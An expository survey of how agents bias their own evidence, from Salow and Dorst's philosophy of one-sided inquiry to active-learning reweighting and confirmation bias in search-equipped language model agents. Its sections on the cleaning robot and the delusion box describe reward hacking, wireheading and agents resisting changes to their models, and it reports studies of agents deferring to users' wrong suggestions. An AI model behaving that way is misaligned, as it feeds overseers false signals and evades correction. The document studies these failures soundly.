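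A thought experiment called transparent Newcomb poses a different problem for the first test. A predictor puts money in a transparent box only if it foresees that the agent, on seeing the money, will leave a second, smaller prize behind. Looking into the box changes nothing, so the agent seems to pass the test, but the contents depend on what the agent would choose after looking. Garrabrant's later definition of observing an event, in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), requires that the agent's choice has no effect on whether the event holds and that, if it does not hold, the choice affects nothing the agent cares about. By that definition, the agent does not observe the contents of the box, even though it can see them. Ordinary sensors don't involve predictors, so this problem rarely arises for the first test.

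### Leading questions and clean corners

Asking a witness "You locked the door, didn't you?" can change the answer, though not whether the witness locked the door yesterday. Suppose that 90% of people who locked the door say yes to a neutral question, as do 20% of those who didn't, and that the leading question raises these figures to 98% and 70%. Starting from even odds, a yes to the neutral question raises the probability that the door was locked to 82%, while a yes to the leading question raises it to only 58%. An investigator who asks the leading question has run a poor test even if they account for the wording, and they distort the result if they report 82%.

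The question might also alter the witness's memory, which serves as the investigator's sensor. Every later interview then relies on the altered memory, and an investigator updating on the answers has to allow for a question that another investigator may have asked weeks earlier. If the question is about an opinion, such as "Don't you think the new manager is rude?", it may alter the fact being investigated. Often nobody can tell whether the question changed the opinion or only the answer, and then the first test has no clear result.

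A cleaning robot that points its camera only at a clean corner passes the first test, because looking at the room doesn't change it. Its belief about the corner is also accurate, but it can still draw the wrong conclusion about the whole room. Suppose the room is equally likely to be entirely clean or half dirty. Seeing that a randomly chosen spot is clean should raise the robot's credence in "entirely clean" to two thirds, because a random spot in a half-dirty room would look clean only half the time. If the robot chose the corner because it already knew the corner was clean, it would have seen a clean spot in either case, so its credence should stay at one half.

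The robot may calculate all this correctly and still have reason to face the corner. If its reward function penalizes dirt in the camera image, the clean view earns a high reward whatever the robot believes about the room. The second test therefore has to be applied separately to each user of the observation, including the reward function and any human supervisor. The robot's own update can pass the test while the reward function fails it by scoring a selected view as if it showed the whole room. It is unclear whether this is also tampering in the sense used in work on reward functions. Turning a camera is normally permitted, but the designer may never have considered that the robot would turn it for this purpose.

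### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models an agent with full control over its observations. Every observation from the environment passes through a *delusion box* before it reaches the agent. The box applies a function $d$ that turns one observation into another, and the agent writes $d$ as part of each action. At first, the box leaves observations unchanged.

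Ring and Orseau argue, mostly without full proofs, that three of four idealised agents would use the box:

- A reinforcement learning agent maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives with its observations. It programs the box to output 1, at the latest when its credence that the box exists exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the reward it expects without using the box. If $\bar r$ is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds.
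- A goal-seeking agent whose goal is defined by its observations produces the observations that satisfy it.
- A prediction-seeking agent earns its payoff by predicting its observations correctly, so it makes them predictable. In effect it builds its own dark room.
- A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. Data that it wrote itself rule out little, so the optimal version doesn't use the box consistently.

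The two tests fit the box awkwardly. Reprogramming it does not change the facts in the environment behind it, so the agents pass the first test. Because they wrote the program, they can also account for it when they update, and an output that is the same in every state then leaves their credences unchanged. An agent can therefore pass both tests while learning nothing, and despite the name of the box it need not believe anything false. The reinforcement learning agent can also alter only the reward and keep receiving accurate information about everything else. In that case only the reward function fails the second test, because it scores the altered record as if it had come from the environment.

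One remedy is to calculate the payoff from the agent's model of the environment instead of its raw observations. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that this requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one will fail in much simpler ways, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves.

Basing the payoff on the agent's beliefs removes the reward for faking a record, but it could give the agent a reason to change how it updates them. In their analysis of reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues show that the agent has no such reason if it evaluates its plans assuming that its current predictive model will also guide its future actions. They assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs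 correctly, or the agent may gain by entering a belief state that the function misinterprets. An agent that anticipates changes to its model may try to prevent them, even when further training would make the model more accurate.

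## Whether a reasoner can bias its own inquiry knowingly

An agent that accounts for how it chose its observations can't expect them to move its credence in the direction it prefers. This claim needs a proof because it has apparent counterexamples. For instance, an inspector who wants to believe that the parts are sound could pick a test that nearly every part passes.

### The average posterior

Before running a test, an agent can work out its posterior after each possible result and average these posteriors, weighting each by the probability of that result. Bayes' rule gives $P(o \mid a)\,P(s \mid o,a) = P(o \mid s,a)\,P(s)$, so the average is

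$$\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,P(s \mid o,a) = \sum_o P(o \mid s,a)\,P(s) = P(s)\sum_o P(o \mid s,a) = P(s).$$

The last step holds because the likelihoods for any one state add up to 1, since the test always gives some result. The proof assumes that choosing $a$ does not change the credence in $s$, which is true if the action neither affects the fact nor reveals anything about it. The proof works for every such test, so switching between them can't change the average.

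Of 1,000 parts given the lenient test, on average 924 pass, of which 140 are faulty, so a pass lowers the credence in a fault only from 0.20 to 0.15. The test flags the other 76, of which 60 are faulty, so a flag raises the credence to 0.79. Passes are far more common than flags, but each one changes the credence much less, so the average credence after the test is still exactly 0.20.

| Test run | Test assumed in the update | Credence in a fault after a pass | Credence in a fault after a flag | Average |
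|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 0.027 (74% of parts) | 0.69 (26%) | 0.20 |
| Lenient | Lenient | 0.15 (92.4%) | 0.79 (7.6%) | 0.20 |
| Lenient | Strict | 0.027 (92.4%) | 0.69 (7.6%) | 0.078 |

When the inspector interprets the lenient test's results as if they came from the strict test, the average credence in a fault falls to 0.078, although one part in five is faulty. The parts and results are the same as in the row above, so the distortion comes from the update, not the choice of test.

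An inspector who sincerely believes the test is strict does not foresee this drop, and expects 26% of parts to fail and the average to stay at 0.20. Only someone who knows the test is lenient can predict the 0.078, and an inspector who knew that could not justify using the strict test's numbers.

### Reading only the believers' books

The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested in *On What Matters* (2011) that someone who wanted to believe in God could look for arguments in favour, and could reduce the risk of finding arguments against by reading books by believers and avoiding books by atheists. Salow quotes the passage in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* and argues that this can't work for a rational person who knows what they are doing.

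Salow's example is a man who wants to believe that his colleagues like him, whether or not they do. He could talk mainly to people who probably think well of him. To decide whether this would bias his inquiry, Salow compares how strongly the man's evidence supports a claim before and after the inquiry. The inquiry is *biased towards* the claim if the expected change in support is positive. An investigation that is certain to settle the claim is unbiased by this definition. If the current support is $x$, it has a chance $x$ of rising by $1-x$ and a chance $1-x$ of falling by $x$, so the expected change is zero.

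The definition concerns evidence, not belief. A person might become more confident of a claim by printing the case for it in a handsome font and the case against it in Comic Sans, but that would exploit a known weakness in their reasoning and leave the evidence as it was. Salow also sets aside two ways of shifting the evidence itself:

- An action can be evidence about the claim. Someone who takes up smoking thereby gets evidence that they will develop lung cancer.
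- An agent can forget. A woman could ask a friend to tell her in a year's time that she is popular, knowing that by then she will have forgotten the request.

Both break the proof above. Smoking changes the credence before any observation arrives, and the forgetful woman's later update leaves out the sensing action she took. Salow's claim is that without such devices, nobody can bias their own inquiry with open eyes. The informal argument has four steps:

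1. What an observation supports depends on background information, including how somebody selected the observation.
2. A person who biases an inquiry intentionally knows how they are selecting the observations.
3. That person already has expectations about what the selection will produce, and their current credence should reflect those expectations.
4. Only a departure from the expectations can then move the credence, and the person can't rationally expect the departures to favour one side.

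Salow supports the first step with the example of a jury. A juror who has heard only the prosecution should keep an open mind, because the prosecution would present incriminating facts whether or not the defendant was guilty. Suppose the juror starts from even odds and there are ten independent leads, each with a 50% chance of proving incriminating if the defendant is guilty and a 20% chance if not. If a lead picked at random proves incriminating, the juror's credence in guilt should rise to 71%. But if the prosecutor checks all ten and presents one incriminating lead if there is any, the juror should respond differently. The prosecutor will find one 99.9% of the time if the defendant is guilty and 89% of the time if not, so hearing it should raise the juror's credence only to 53%. If the prosecutor has nothing to present, it should fall below 1%.

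The third step answers Parfit. A reader who is confident that a creationist book contains facts that are hard to explain by evolution is already confident that such facts exist, so their present view of evolution should allow for them. Reading the book will then weaken the case for evolution only if the facts are more impressive than the reader expected, and will strengthen it if they are less impressive. Similarly, someone who asks a loyal friend to speak only if the news is good must treat silence as bad news.

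The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, and Salow concedes that the informal case for that step isn't conclusive. Someone might still hope to find a cleverer scheme.

### Stopping while ahead

Controlling when the inquiry ends seems like a cleverer scheme. Suppose a coin is either fair or biased towards heads, and an investigator who hopes it is biased keeps tossing it until heads outnumber tails. This is certain to happen eventually with either coin.

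Salow points out that stopping once heads outnumber tails does not always produce evidence for the biased coin, since 50 heads and 49 tails are much more typical of a fair one. If the biased coin lands heads three times in four and the investigator starts from even odds, stopping after one toss raises the credence in bias to 60%, and stopping after three raises it to 53%. Stopping after five lowers it to 46%, and longer sequences lower it further. The investigator has about a 76% chance of ending with evidence for bias. But that evidence is always weak, whereas evidence against bias can be overwhelming, so the average final credence stays at 50%.

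An investigator's goal can still affect how often they get a welcome result. Salow takes an example from Thomas Kelly, in which a person wants their evidence to support a claim to degree 0.9 and is indifferent to anything less. The person can keep inquiring until the support reaches 0.9 and then stop. This raises their chance of getting what they want without making the inquiry biased by Salow's definition. But if support starts at 0.5, the chance of ending at 0.9 or above can't exceed $0.5/0.9$, or about 56%, because otherwise the average final support would be above 0.5.

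The inspector has the same freedom. Suppose the factory pays the inspector a bonus whenever their final credence that a part is faulty is below 0.16. They would earn it for 92.4% of parts with the lenient test and 74% with the strict test. If the limit is 0.05, they can earn it only with the strict test. Choosing a test to earn the bonus may be bad for the factory, but the inspector's credences remain accurate.

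### Knowing what one's evidence is

The proof lists the possible observations as separate results and assumes that the agent can tell which one it got. Salow states this assumption as the *access principle*: one's evidence always entails what is and what is not part of it.

The proof works if this principle holds, if only truths can be evidence, and if the agent loses no information, because each possible state of the world then belongs to exactly one possible body of evidence. Salow's version also assumes an idealised agent that sees every logical consequence of what it knows, discovers no new possibilities, and has no doubts about how strongly a given piece of evidence supports a claim.

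Many philosophers reject the access principle, and Salow uses a red wall to illustrate why. Someone who sees the wall in good light seems to have conclusive evidence that it is red. Someone who sees a white wall under a red lamp has only the evidence that it looks red, and can't tell that any evidence is missing. Saying that both people have only evidence of how the wall looks seems to invite scepticism, since a brain in a vat could have the same experiences with no wall there.

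But if that account of the wall is right, the man who wants to be popular has a scheme. He finds a white wall and asks a friend who knows the truth to paint it red if he is popular and to shine a red light on it if he isn't. Then he looks. If he is popular, he gets conclusive evidence of it. If he isn't, his evidence rules nothing out and his credence stays where it was. From a starting point of 50%, the average posterior is

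$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75.$$

The access principle would block the scheme. If the man could tell from his evidence that it did not include "the wall is red", he could infer that the wall was white and that he was unpopular. His credence that he was popular would then fall to 0, and the average would again be 0.5. If both walls gave him only the evidence that the wall looks red, his credence would not change.

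Salow finds it absurd that anyone could learn about their popularity in this one-sided way, and concludes that the account of the wall must be wrong. One reply is that a person shouldn't become more confident when they can't tell what evidence they have received. Salow answers with the unmarked clock, which a viewer can read only to within one position. The friend sets the hand to 53 if the man is popular and otherwise tosses a coin to choose between 52 and 54. If he is popular, looking rules out none of the three settings. If he isn't, looking rules out one of the two settings that would mean he is unpopular, and his credence in being popular rises from 50% to 67%. The wall can raise his confidence only if he is popular, and the clock only if he isn't, so using both guarantees him evidence of popularity. He knows this in advance, so he can't claim not to know that he has received it.

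Salow shows that every failure of the access principle contains a pattern like the one in the wall or clock example. So if the principle is false, someone in a suitable set-up could bias their own inquiry. Salow prefers to keep the principle but calls this conclusion radical, since a rational person can apparently be wrong about almost anything, and it is unclear why what their evidence includes should be an exception.

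Das, in *The Value of Biased Information*, accepts that rational agents could bias their inquiries, and works out what they would lose by doing so. Das defines bias more strictly than Salow, requiring that the agent's credence rise whatever happens. In the main example, a person is 99% confident that a wall is red and made of sandalwood. The person gives a 0.5% chance to the wall being white under a red light and a 0.5% chance to it being ordinary wood with sandalwood perfume on it, and knows that it can't be both. Suppose each sense gives conclusive evidence whenever it works. If both senses work, looking at the wall and smelling it raises the person's credence to 100%. If one sense is misled, the other still rules out one of the two tricks, and the credence rises to about 99.5%.

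Suppose the person can choose between a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red sandalwood and a certain payment of 0.9925. Before looking, the certain payment is better, because the bet is worth 0.99. After looking, the person always prefers the bet. A free look therefore costs them 0.0025 on average, by their own prior credences. Das proves that some decision of this kind exists for every update that is guaranteed to raise a credence. Good's theorem on free information fails for an agent that updates this way, which gives a designer a practical reason to avoid building one. By contrast, looking at the simple red wall never leads to a worse choice on average.

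Salow (2017) takes an intermediate position in *Elusive Externalism*, proposing that the access principle is false but that its counterexamples are "elusive", because rational agents can't suspect that they themselves are counterexamples. If so, a person's evidence might sometimes shift in a one-sided way, but nobody could rationally plan on it.

### Predictable shifts from ambiguous evidence

The most developed case against Salow, in Dorst's *Rational Polarization* (2023), starts from the observation that people often predict changes in their own opinions. In 1961, the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. He had no view on whether one can separate statements that are true by meaning alone from the rest. Most students at Oxford thought so and most at Harvard didn't, so he could predict how his opinion would move once he had chosen. Dorst uses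 this and similar cases to argue that such predictable shifts can be rational.

Dorst allows an agent's evidence to be *ambiguous*, meaning that the agent should be unsure how much confidence the evidence warrants. An update counts as rational if, for any decision with fixed options, the agent expects to do at least as well by deciding after the update as by deciding before it. Dorst proves that every update that meets this standard keeps the average credence constant if evidence is never ambiguous, but some change it if evidence can be ambiguous.

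In the main example, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters with gaps can be completed to make an English word. A fair coin determines whether it can. Suppose she finds a word half the time when there is one. If she finds one, she should be certain that a word exists. If she finds nothing, the standard Bayesian calculation gives a credence of 1/3 that a word exists. Her average credence is then $\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac34 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac12$, as the proof requires.

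Dorst thinks that this leaves something out. A string that has a completion often looks like a word, and Haley can respond to this without being sure that she has noticed it. In the model, her rational credence after finding nothing is 2/3 if a word exists and 1/3 if it doesn't, although she can't tell for certain which of these figures is right. Her average is then

$$\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac14 \times \tfrac23 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac{7}{12} \approx 0.58.$$

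This update is never less accurate than the standard one and is more accurate whenever Haley misses a word. It always moves her credence towards the truth, but further when there is a word than when there isn't. A standard Bayesian would object that if Haley can respond to the look of the string, that look should be one of the listed results, and the average would return to 0.5. Dorst answers that this assumes people can identify with certainty whatever they can respond to at all, so the disagreement is again over the access principle.

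Dorst tested whether people shift in this way. For some participants, the string had a completion if a coin landed heads, and for others if it landed tails. The first group's average credence in heads ended at 57.7% and the second group's at 36.3%. Other participants saw marbles drawn from urns, evidence designed to be sometimes weak but never ambiguous, and their opinions diverged much less. The experiment supports the claim that failed searches leave people with lopsided beliefs. As Dorst acknowledges, it doesn't show that participants could predict the shift themselves, only that the experimenter could. It also can't settle whether their credences were rational. Participants would show a similar gap if they simply didn't lower their credence enough after finding no completion.

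*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the standard view. The discussion there centers on why a person who expects a contract to be worth less to them in a moment would refuse to sell it at today's price. Haley's case is the reverse, because she expects the contract to be worth more to her later. Suppose she sells, for 0.50, a contract that pays 1 if there is a word, and then buys it back at whatever her new credence ought to be. She loses 1/12 per contract on average. Dorst's standard doesn't cover this, because the price varies with the right answer. But Haley could also learn from the price, since an offer at 1/3 would reveal that there was no word. If she took account of that, she would not buy.

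Dorst wants to explain much larger shifts than the one from 0.50 to 0.58. If Haley does many puzzles with independent coins, her credences in heads will average about 0.58, so she will become almost certain that more than half of the coins landed heads. She can predict this change at the start, when her credence that more than half landed heads is at most 50%. Each step still improves her expected accuracy about the coins, but the sequence as a whole doesn't.

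Dorst has to weaken the standard to get this result. Under the full standard, an agent that starts at 0.5 has at most a 56% chance of ending at 0.9 or above, the same limit as for the person who stops while ahead. Haley exceeds it because she forgets each string after judging it but keeps her opinion about the coin. Dorst also describes a version without forgetting, in which the question she cares about changes from one puzzle to the next. Salow's argument never applied to agents who forget, so the large shifts don't refute it. They show that forgetting the details can be enough to exceed the limit, even if the agent remembers every conclusion.

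Dorst applies the model to how people examine unwelcome evidence. Kelly had argued that it is reasonable to look harder for flaws in a surprising study. But he added that someone who knows they are doing this should not be surprised to find flaws only there, and should become less confident of their original view if they find none. Dorst replies that looking for a flaw is like looking for a word, because finding one gives clear evidence but failing to find one leaves it unclear what to think. In simulations, agents who chose whichever study they expected to learn most from still polarised if they were better at finding flaws in studies that supported one side.

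### Which agents meet the premises

MoBayes, the system for medical interviews, comes close to Salow's ideal reasoner because its Bayesian module records which question it asked and updates with an explicit likelihood. By the module's own model, no choice of question can shift its average credence in a disease. This guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If the language model that turns a patient's words into findings tends to miss one symptom, the diagnoses will drift in a direction that the module could not predict, though an outsider could.

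People often fail to meet the premises. Salow accepts that Parfit's method may be quite effective at producing the desired belief, because people give too little weight to how they got their evidence. Dorst cites research in which people who knew about such biases still showed them. People also forget where they learned things, and they rarely see everything that follows from what they know.

Vision-language models fail on that last point too, as Ge and colleagues' experiments with enlarged pixels showed. Such a model is in a position similar to Haley's, since its data support a conclusion it hasn't yet drawn. A planner that chose which regions to enlarge could in principle push the model's estimates in a predictable direction without collecting new data.

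Agents made of separate parts have a further weakness. Salow's argument applies to a single reasoner who chooses the observation and knows about the choice when updating. Suppose instead that a planner picks the lenient test, but a perception module always updates as if the test were strict. The module calculates that its average credence in a fault will stay at 0.20, while the planner can calculate that it will fall to 0.078. The planner can then bias the module, as the woman with the helpful friend biases her forgetful future self. To prevent this, the designer has to give the module the sensing action along with the result, or else rely on statistical corrections for selection afterwards.

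## Distortion in learning systems that ignore how their data were chosen

Most learning systems need such corrections because they don't account for the sensing action. A neural network usually learns by adjusting its parameters to minimise the unweighted average of its errors on the examples it receives, with no term for the rule that selected them. If the rule favours unusual examples, the network fits them as though they were typical. The proof that an ideal reasoner can't bias its own inquiry therefore doesn't apply to such a system.

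### Labelling the hardest examples

In *active learning*, a program chooses which examples from a pool a person should label. This saves money when labels are expensive, as in medical imaging. The program usually picks the examples likely to improve it most, so the labelled set contains a larger share of hard and unusual cases than the pool does. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that the average error on the labelled set is therefore a biased estimate of the average error on the whole pool, and is usually too high.

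Their remedy is to pick examples at random with known, unequal probabilities and to give less weight to those the rule favoured. Let the pool contain $N$ examples, of which the program will label $M$, and let $q_m$ be the probability with which it picked the $m$-th one from those remaining. That example gets the weight

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right).$$

If the program picks uniformly, every weight is 1. Suppose it will label 10 examples out of 100, so that a uniform first pick would give each example a 1% chance. If the example it picks first had a 5% chance of selection, the weight is 0.27, and if the chance was 0.5%, the weight is 1.91. For a model fixed in advance, the expected value of the weighted average error equals the pool's true average error.

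Whether this bias matters for a Bayesian is disputed. David MacKay dismissed it in 1992, as Farquhar and colleagues note, arguing that an exact Bayesian update needs no weights. The reply is that his argument assumes a well-specified model, meaning roughly that the truth is among the model's hypotheses. For example, no straight line fits curved data everywhere, so the best line depends on how common each region of the data is, and a sample with too many unusual points gives the wrong one. In an experiment of this kind, Farquhar and colleagues found that the weights brought the fit close to the ideal.

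Weighting the training examples to correct for how they were chosen removed the selection bias but slightly worsened neural networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training error underestimates its error on new examples. Choosing hard examples raises the training error and had partly offset this underestimate, but the weights removed that offset. Weighting is therefore safer for evaluating a finished model than for training a large one.

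### Options dropped after bad luck

Selection can also bias an average when earlier results determine how much data each option gets. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, give the example of a clinical trial that assigns more patients to treatments that start well. They prove that each option's observed average then tends to be lower than its true average, even for the best option. The proof requires that better past results never make an option less likely to be picked and, with three or more options, that the results of an unpicked option don't affect the choice among the others.

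An option with a lucky start gets more trials, which bring its average back towards the true value, but one with an unlucky start gets few or none, so its average stays too low.

Suppose a factory tries out two new suppliers, A and B, and half of each supplier's parts are sound. An inspector tests one part from each, and then a third part from whichever supplier did better, or from A if they tie. By Nie and colleagues' formula, the average for A falls short of the true share by

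$$\tfrac12\,\mu_A(1-\mu_A)\,\mu_B = 0.0625,$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the true shares of sound parts. The shortfall for B is the same here, so each supplier appears on average to deliver 43.75% sound parts instead of 50%.

The inspector can correct this bias by making the choice partly random. Suppose the third part comes from the leading supplier with probability 0.8 and from the other with probability 0.2, and A again counts as the leader after a tie. The ordinary estimate for A is the share of its tested parts that were sound. For the reweighted estimate, the inspector scores a sound part as 1 and a faulty one as 0, divides A's third score by the probability of testing A, and averages the result with A's first score. If the third part came from B, A's third score is 0. The table gives the expected estimate after each of the four equally likely starts.

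| First part from A, from B | Chance that A is tested again | Ordinary estimate for A | Reweighted estimate for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, sound | 80% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Sound, faulty | 80% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Faulty, sound | 20% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Faulty, faulty | 80% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 0.4625 | 0.50 |

After finding a faulty part from A and a sound one from B, the inspector returns to A only one time in five, but a sound part found on that return counts five times. This weighting restores the correct average. The ordinary estimate stays too low because it doesn't correct for the selection rule.

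Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the extreme case the *hot stove effect*. A cat that burns itself on a stove may then avoid all stoves, including cold ones, and so never learn that cold stoves are safe. They offer the effect as an alternative explanation for apparent risk aversion and resistance to change, which people usually attribute to character or culture.

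A learner's estimate can be biased even if it never avoids an option completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) considers an option whose payoffs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first average was positive but only once more if it was negative. The expected final average is −0.141, and the final average is negative 58.7% of the time. This happens because a first average of +1 shrinks to about 0.17 on average after ten more trials, whereas −1 shrinks only to about −0.67 after one.

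A Bayesian learner, who gives small samples less weight, avoids the bias on average. But Denrell proves that, with normally distributed payoffs and priors, most Bayesian learners' estimates still end up below the prior mean if a better first impression leads to more sampling. The minority of estimates that end up above the prior mean are further from it, which balances the average. Most people in a perfectly rational group could therefore have too low an opinion of a restaurant.

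### What reweighting cannot recover

Reweighting the data requires a logged probability for every choice, and none can be zero. The inspector's original rule fails the second requirement because it either always returned to a supplier or never did. Applying the same weights to its results leaves the estimate for A at 43.75% and lowers the estimate for B to 31%. Missing results count as zero, and no heavily weighted results make up for them.

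If an agent never consults an archive, its search log will be the same whether the archive supports or refutes the agent's conclusion, so no formula applied to the log can distinguish the two cases.

Farquhar and colleagues calculate that, in active learning, if the selection rule gives some examples no chance of selection, the corrected estimate omits their contribution to the average error. If 20 of 100 examples have no chance of selection and the average error on those 20 is 0.5, the estimate is too low by 0.1. They recommend giving every example some chance, for instance by occasionally picking one uniformly at random.

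When that is impossible, an interval is more honest than a single estimate. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, score documents from −1, for strong evidence against a claim, to 1, for strong evidence in its favour. If a fraction $\rho$ of the documents is unreachable and the reachable ones average $\theta_+$, the average for the whole collection lies between

$$(1-\rho)\,\theta_+ - \rho \quad\text{and}\quad (1-\rho)\,\theta_+ + \rho.$$

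If a fifth of the documents are unreachable and the rest average 0.5, the true average could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. Reading more of the reachable documents can't narrow that range.

Even with a complete log, reweighting can make an estimate erratic. If supplier A does worse than supplier B at first, then gets an unlikely second test and passes it, the reweighted estimate is that 250% of A's parts are sound. Such errors average out over many repetitions, but an agent that searches only once needs a way to limit them.

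### Agents that choose what they read

A language model agent collects data while its parameters stay fixed. It adds what it reads to its *context*, the text from which it produces its next step. Each document can therefore affect what the agent searches for next, which documents it opens and when it stops. The context also contains the agent's queries, so the agent could in principle take into account how it searched.

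In a 1960 test of one-sided inquiry, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule, which they could discover by proposing other triples. Someone who guesses "even numbers rising by two" may try 8-10-12. But that triple also fits the real rule, "any increasing numbers", so a yes doesn't show which rule is correct. They could learn that their guess was wrong by trying 1-2-3, which fits only the real rule.

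Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, tested eleven language model configurations on a version of this game, with 80 games per configuration and up to 45 turns per game. Without special instructions, the models proposed between 0.14 and 0.72 triples that did not fit their current guess for every triple that did. Models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often. The ratio is an imperfect measure of bias, since a triple that fits the guess can still refute it if the real rule is narrower. Jhaveri and colleagues accept it because their hidden rules are generally broad.

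Two instructions developed for people were also tested. The first was to construct a triple opposite in some respect to the last one, and the second was to track both the rule and its complement. Across the six configurations that reasoned at length before answering, average success rose from 42% with neither instruction to about 56% with either one. The other five configurations improved less with the first instruction, from 19% to 25%, and fell to 13% with the second.

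In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested newer models on document search. They built collections of 19 to 29 fictional documents, with evidence for both a right and a wrong answer. An agent could search by keyword and open documents, with a limit of eight actions in total. In one condition, the user suggested the wrong answer, admitted being unsure and asked the agent to check.

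| Model | Fall in accuracy (points) | Fall in searches that found opposing evidence (points) | Fall in searches that opened it (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. The two GPT models often failed to find the opposing evidence, whereas Qwen3-Next usually found it but opened it less often. The last three models in the table mostly opened it but still answered incorrectly more often.

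These failures could have occurred even if the models had no goal of confirming the suggestion. The search tool ranked documents by matching words, so an agent that merely copied the suggested name into its query would get more documents supporting it. The models may also have treated the user's suggestion as reliable.

Xiao and Yu also varied the order of the first search results. Putting a document for the wrong answer first made agents adopt that answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points in the nine models with a clear effect. When models received all the evidence at once, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. Part of this difference probably comes from the set-up, since the searching agents had only three actions and couldn't open all five relevant documents, which made early results matter more.

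Telling agents to look for opposing evidence had mixed results. Qwen3-Next opened such evidence 22.5 points more often and gained 23 points in accuracy, while MiniMax M2.5 opened it 7 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. Broader searches help only if the model uses what it finds. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 68 of the runs it examined (72%), evidence against the agent's mistake was available before the failure became visible. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of those runs. Reweighting corrects for how evidence was selected, so it can't fix an agent's failure to act on the evidence available to it.

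Agents may also select sources by who wrote them. *Mind the (Belief) Gap* (2025) gave 50 agents political preferences and let them learn several sources' politics and their accuracy on a pattern-recognition task. The agents chose politically similar sources at least 70% of the time, even when a dissimilar source was more accurate. Because the researchers assigned the preferences, the result shows that a preference can distort an agent's choice of evidence, but not how often ordinary agents have such preferences.

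Commercial research agents often produce one-sided reports too. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked them leading questions about debated issues and called an answer one-sided unless it included points both for and against. By this measure, 54.7% of the answers from GPT-5's deep research mode were one-sided, as were 63.1% from You.com's and 94.8% from Copilot's. The figures cover only the finished reports, so an agent may have read both sides and left one out.

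### Correcting an agent's reading

Xiao and colleagues try to correct for an agent's choice of documents. They first predict the score of every document in a fixed collection. When the agent opens a document, its actual score shows how wrong the prediction was, and that error corrects the estimate for the whole collection:

$$\hat\theta = \bar m + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Y_t - m_t}{N\,p_t\,s_t}.$$

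$\bar m$ is the average predicted score, $N$ the number of documents, $K$ the maximum number of search rounds and $T$ the number completed. In round $t$, $Y_t$ is the actual score of the opened document and $m_t$ its predicted score. The agent reached round $t$ with probability $s_t$ and chose that document with probability $p_t$. To limit extreme results, the method then moves the estimate part of the way back towards $\bar m$.

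On 200 medical review questions, the correction reduced the average error to 0.158, from 0.174 for a plain average of the documents read. Without the last step, the error was 0.189, worse than with no correction. In a test with a publicly available research agent, the error fell from 0.573 to 0.229. But the predictions alone, which ignored everything the agent read, had an error of 0.240, so the weights contributed little to that reduction.

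The researchers could log the probabilities because they replaced the agent's search tool with one that drew documents at random from a known collection. On the open web, nobody has a complete list of candidate documents, and the chance that an agent will write a query that finds a particular page is usually unknown.

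## Whether attention selects the input or alters it

Correcting for selection requires a record of what the agent selected. A search log lists an agent's queries, and a robot can record where it pointed its camera. Attention can also work inside perception, where it may leave no record. A driver looking straight ahead can watch the pavement for pedestrians without moving their eyes, and someone searching for a red folder may find that red things stand out all over the office. Both people's goals direct their attention, and it is hard to say whether they have chosen an observation or altered one.

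### Whether goals reach into vision

In the 1940s and 1950s the psychologist Jerome Bruner argued that needs and values shape what people see. Hungry people were more likely to see food, and poor children judged coins to be larger than richer children did. Pylyshyn reviews this work in *Is Vision Continuous with Cognition?* (1999) and rejects its conclusion. He calls a process *cognitively penetrable* if a person's goals and beliefs change what it computes in a way that makes sense given the content of those goals and beliefs. Solving a crossword is penetrable, because telling someone a relevant fact changes their answer.

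Pylyshyn claims that early vision, which works out the three-dimensional shapes of surfaces, is not penetrable. Goals can direct attention before early vision starts, and beliefs can affect how a person identifies the result afterwards. Attention may also strengthen or weaken the output of particular feature detectors. Pylyshyn doesn't count this as penetration either, because the change has no logical connection to what the person believes or wants.

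In *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), Firestone and Scholl count more than 175 papers since 1995 that report effects of thought on perception, such as hills looking steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks. They argue that none of these papers gives compelling evidence that thought changes vision directly. They compare many shifts of attention to moving the eyes or turning off the lights. A dark room looks the same whether someone switched off the lights on purpose or by accident, and they say attention likewise has the same effect whatever the reason for it.

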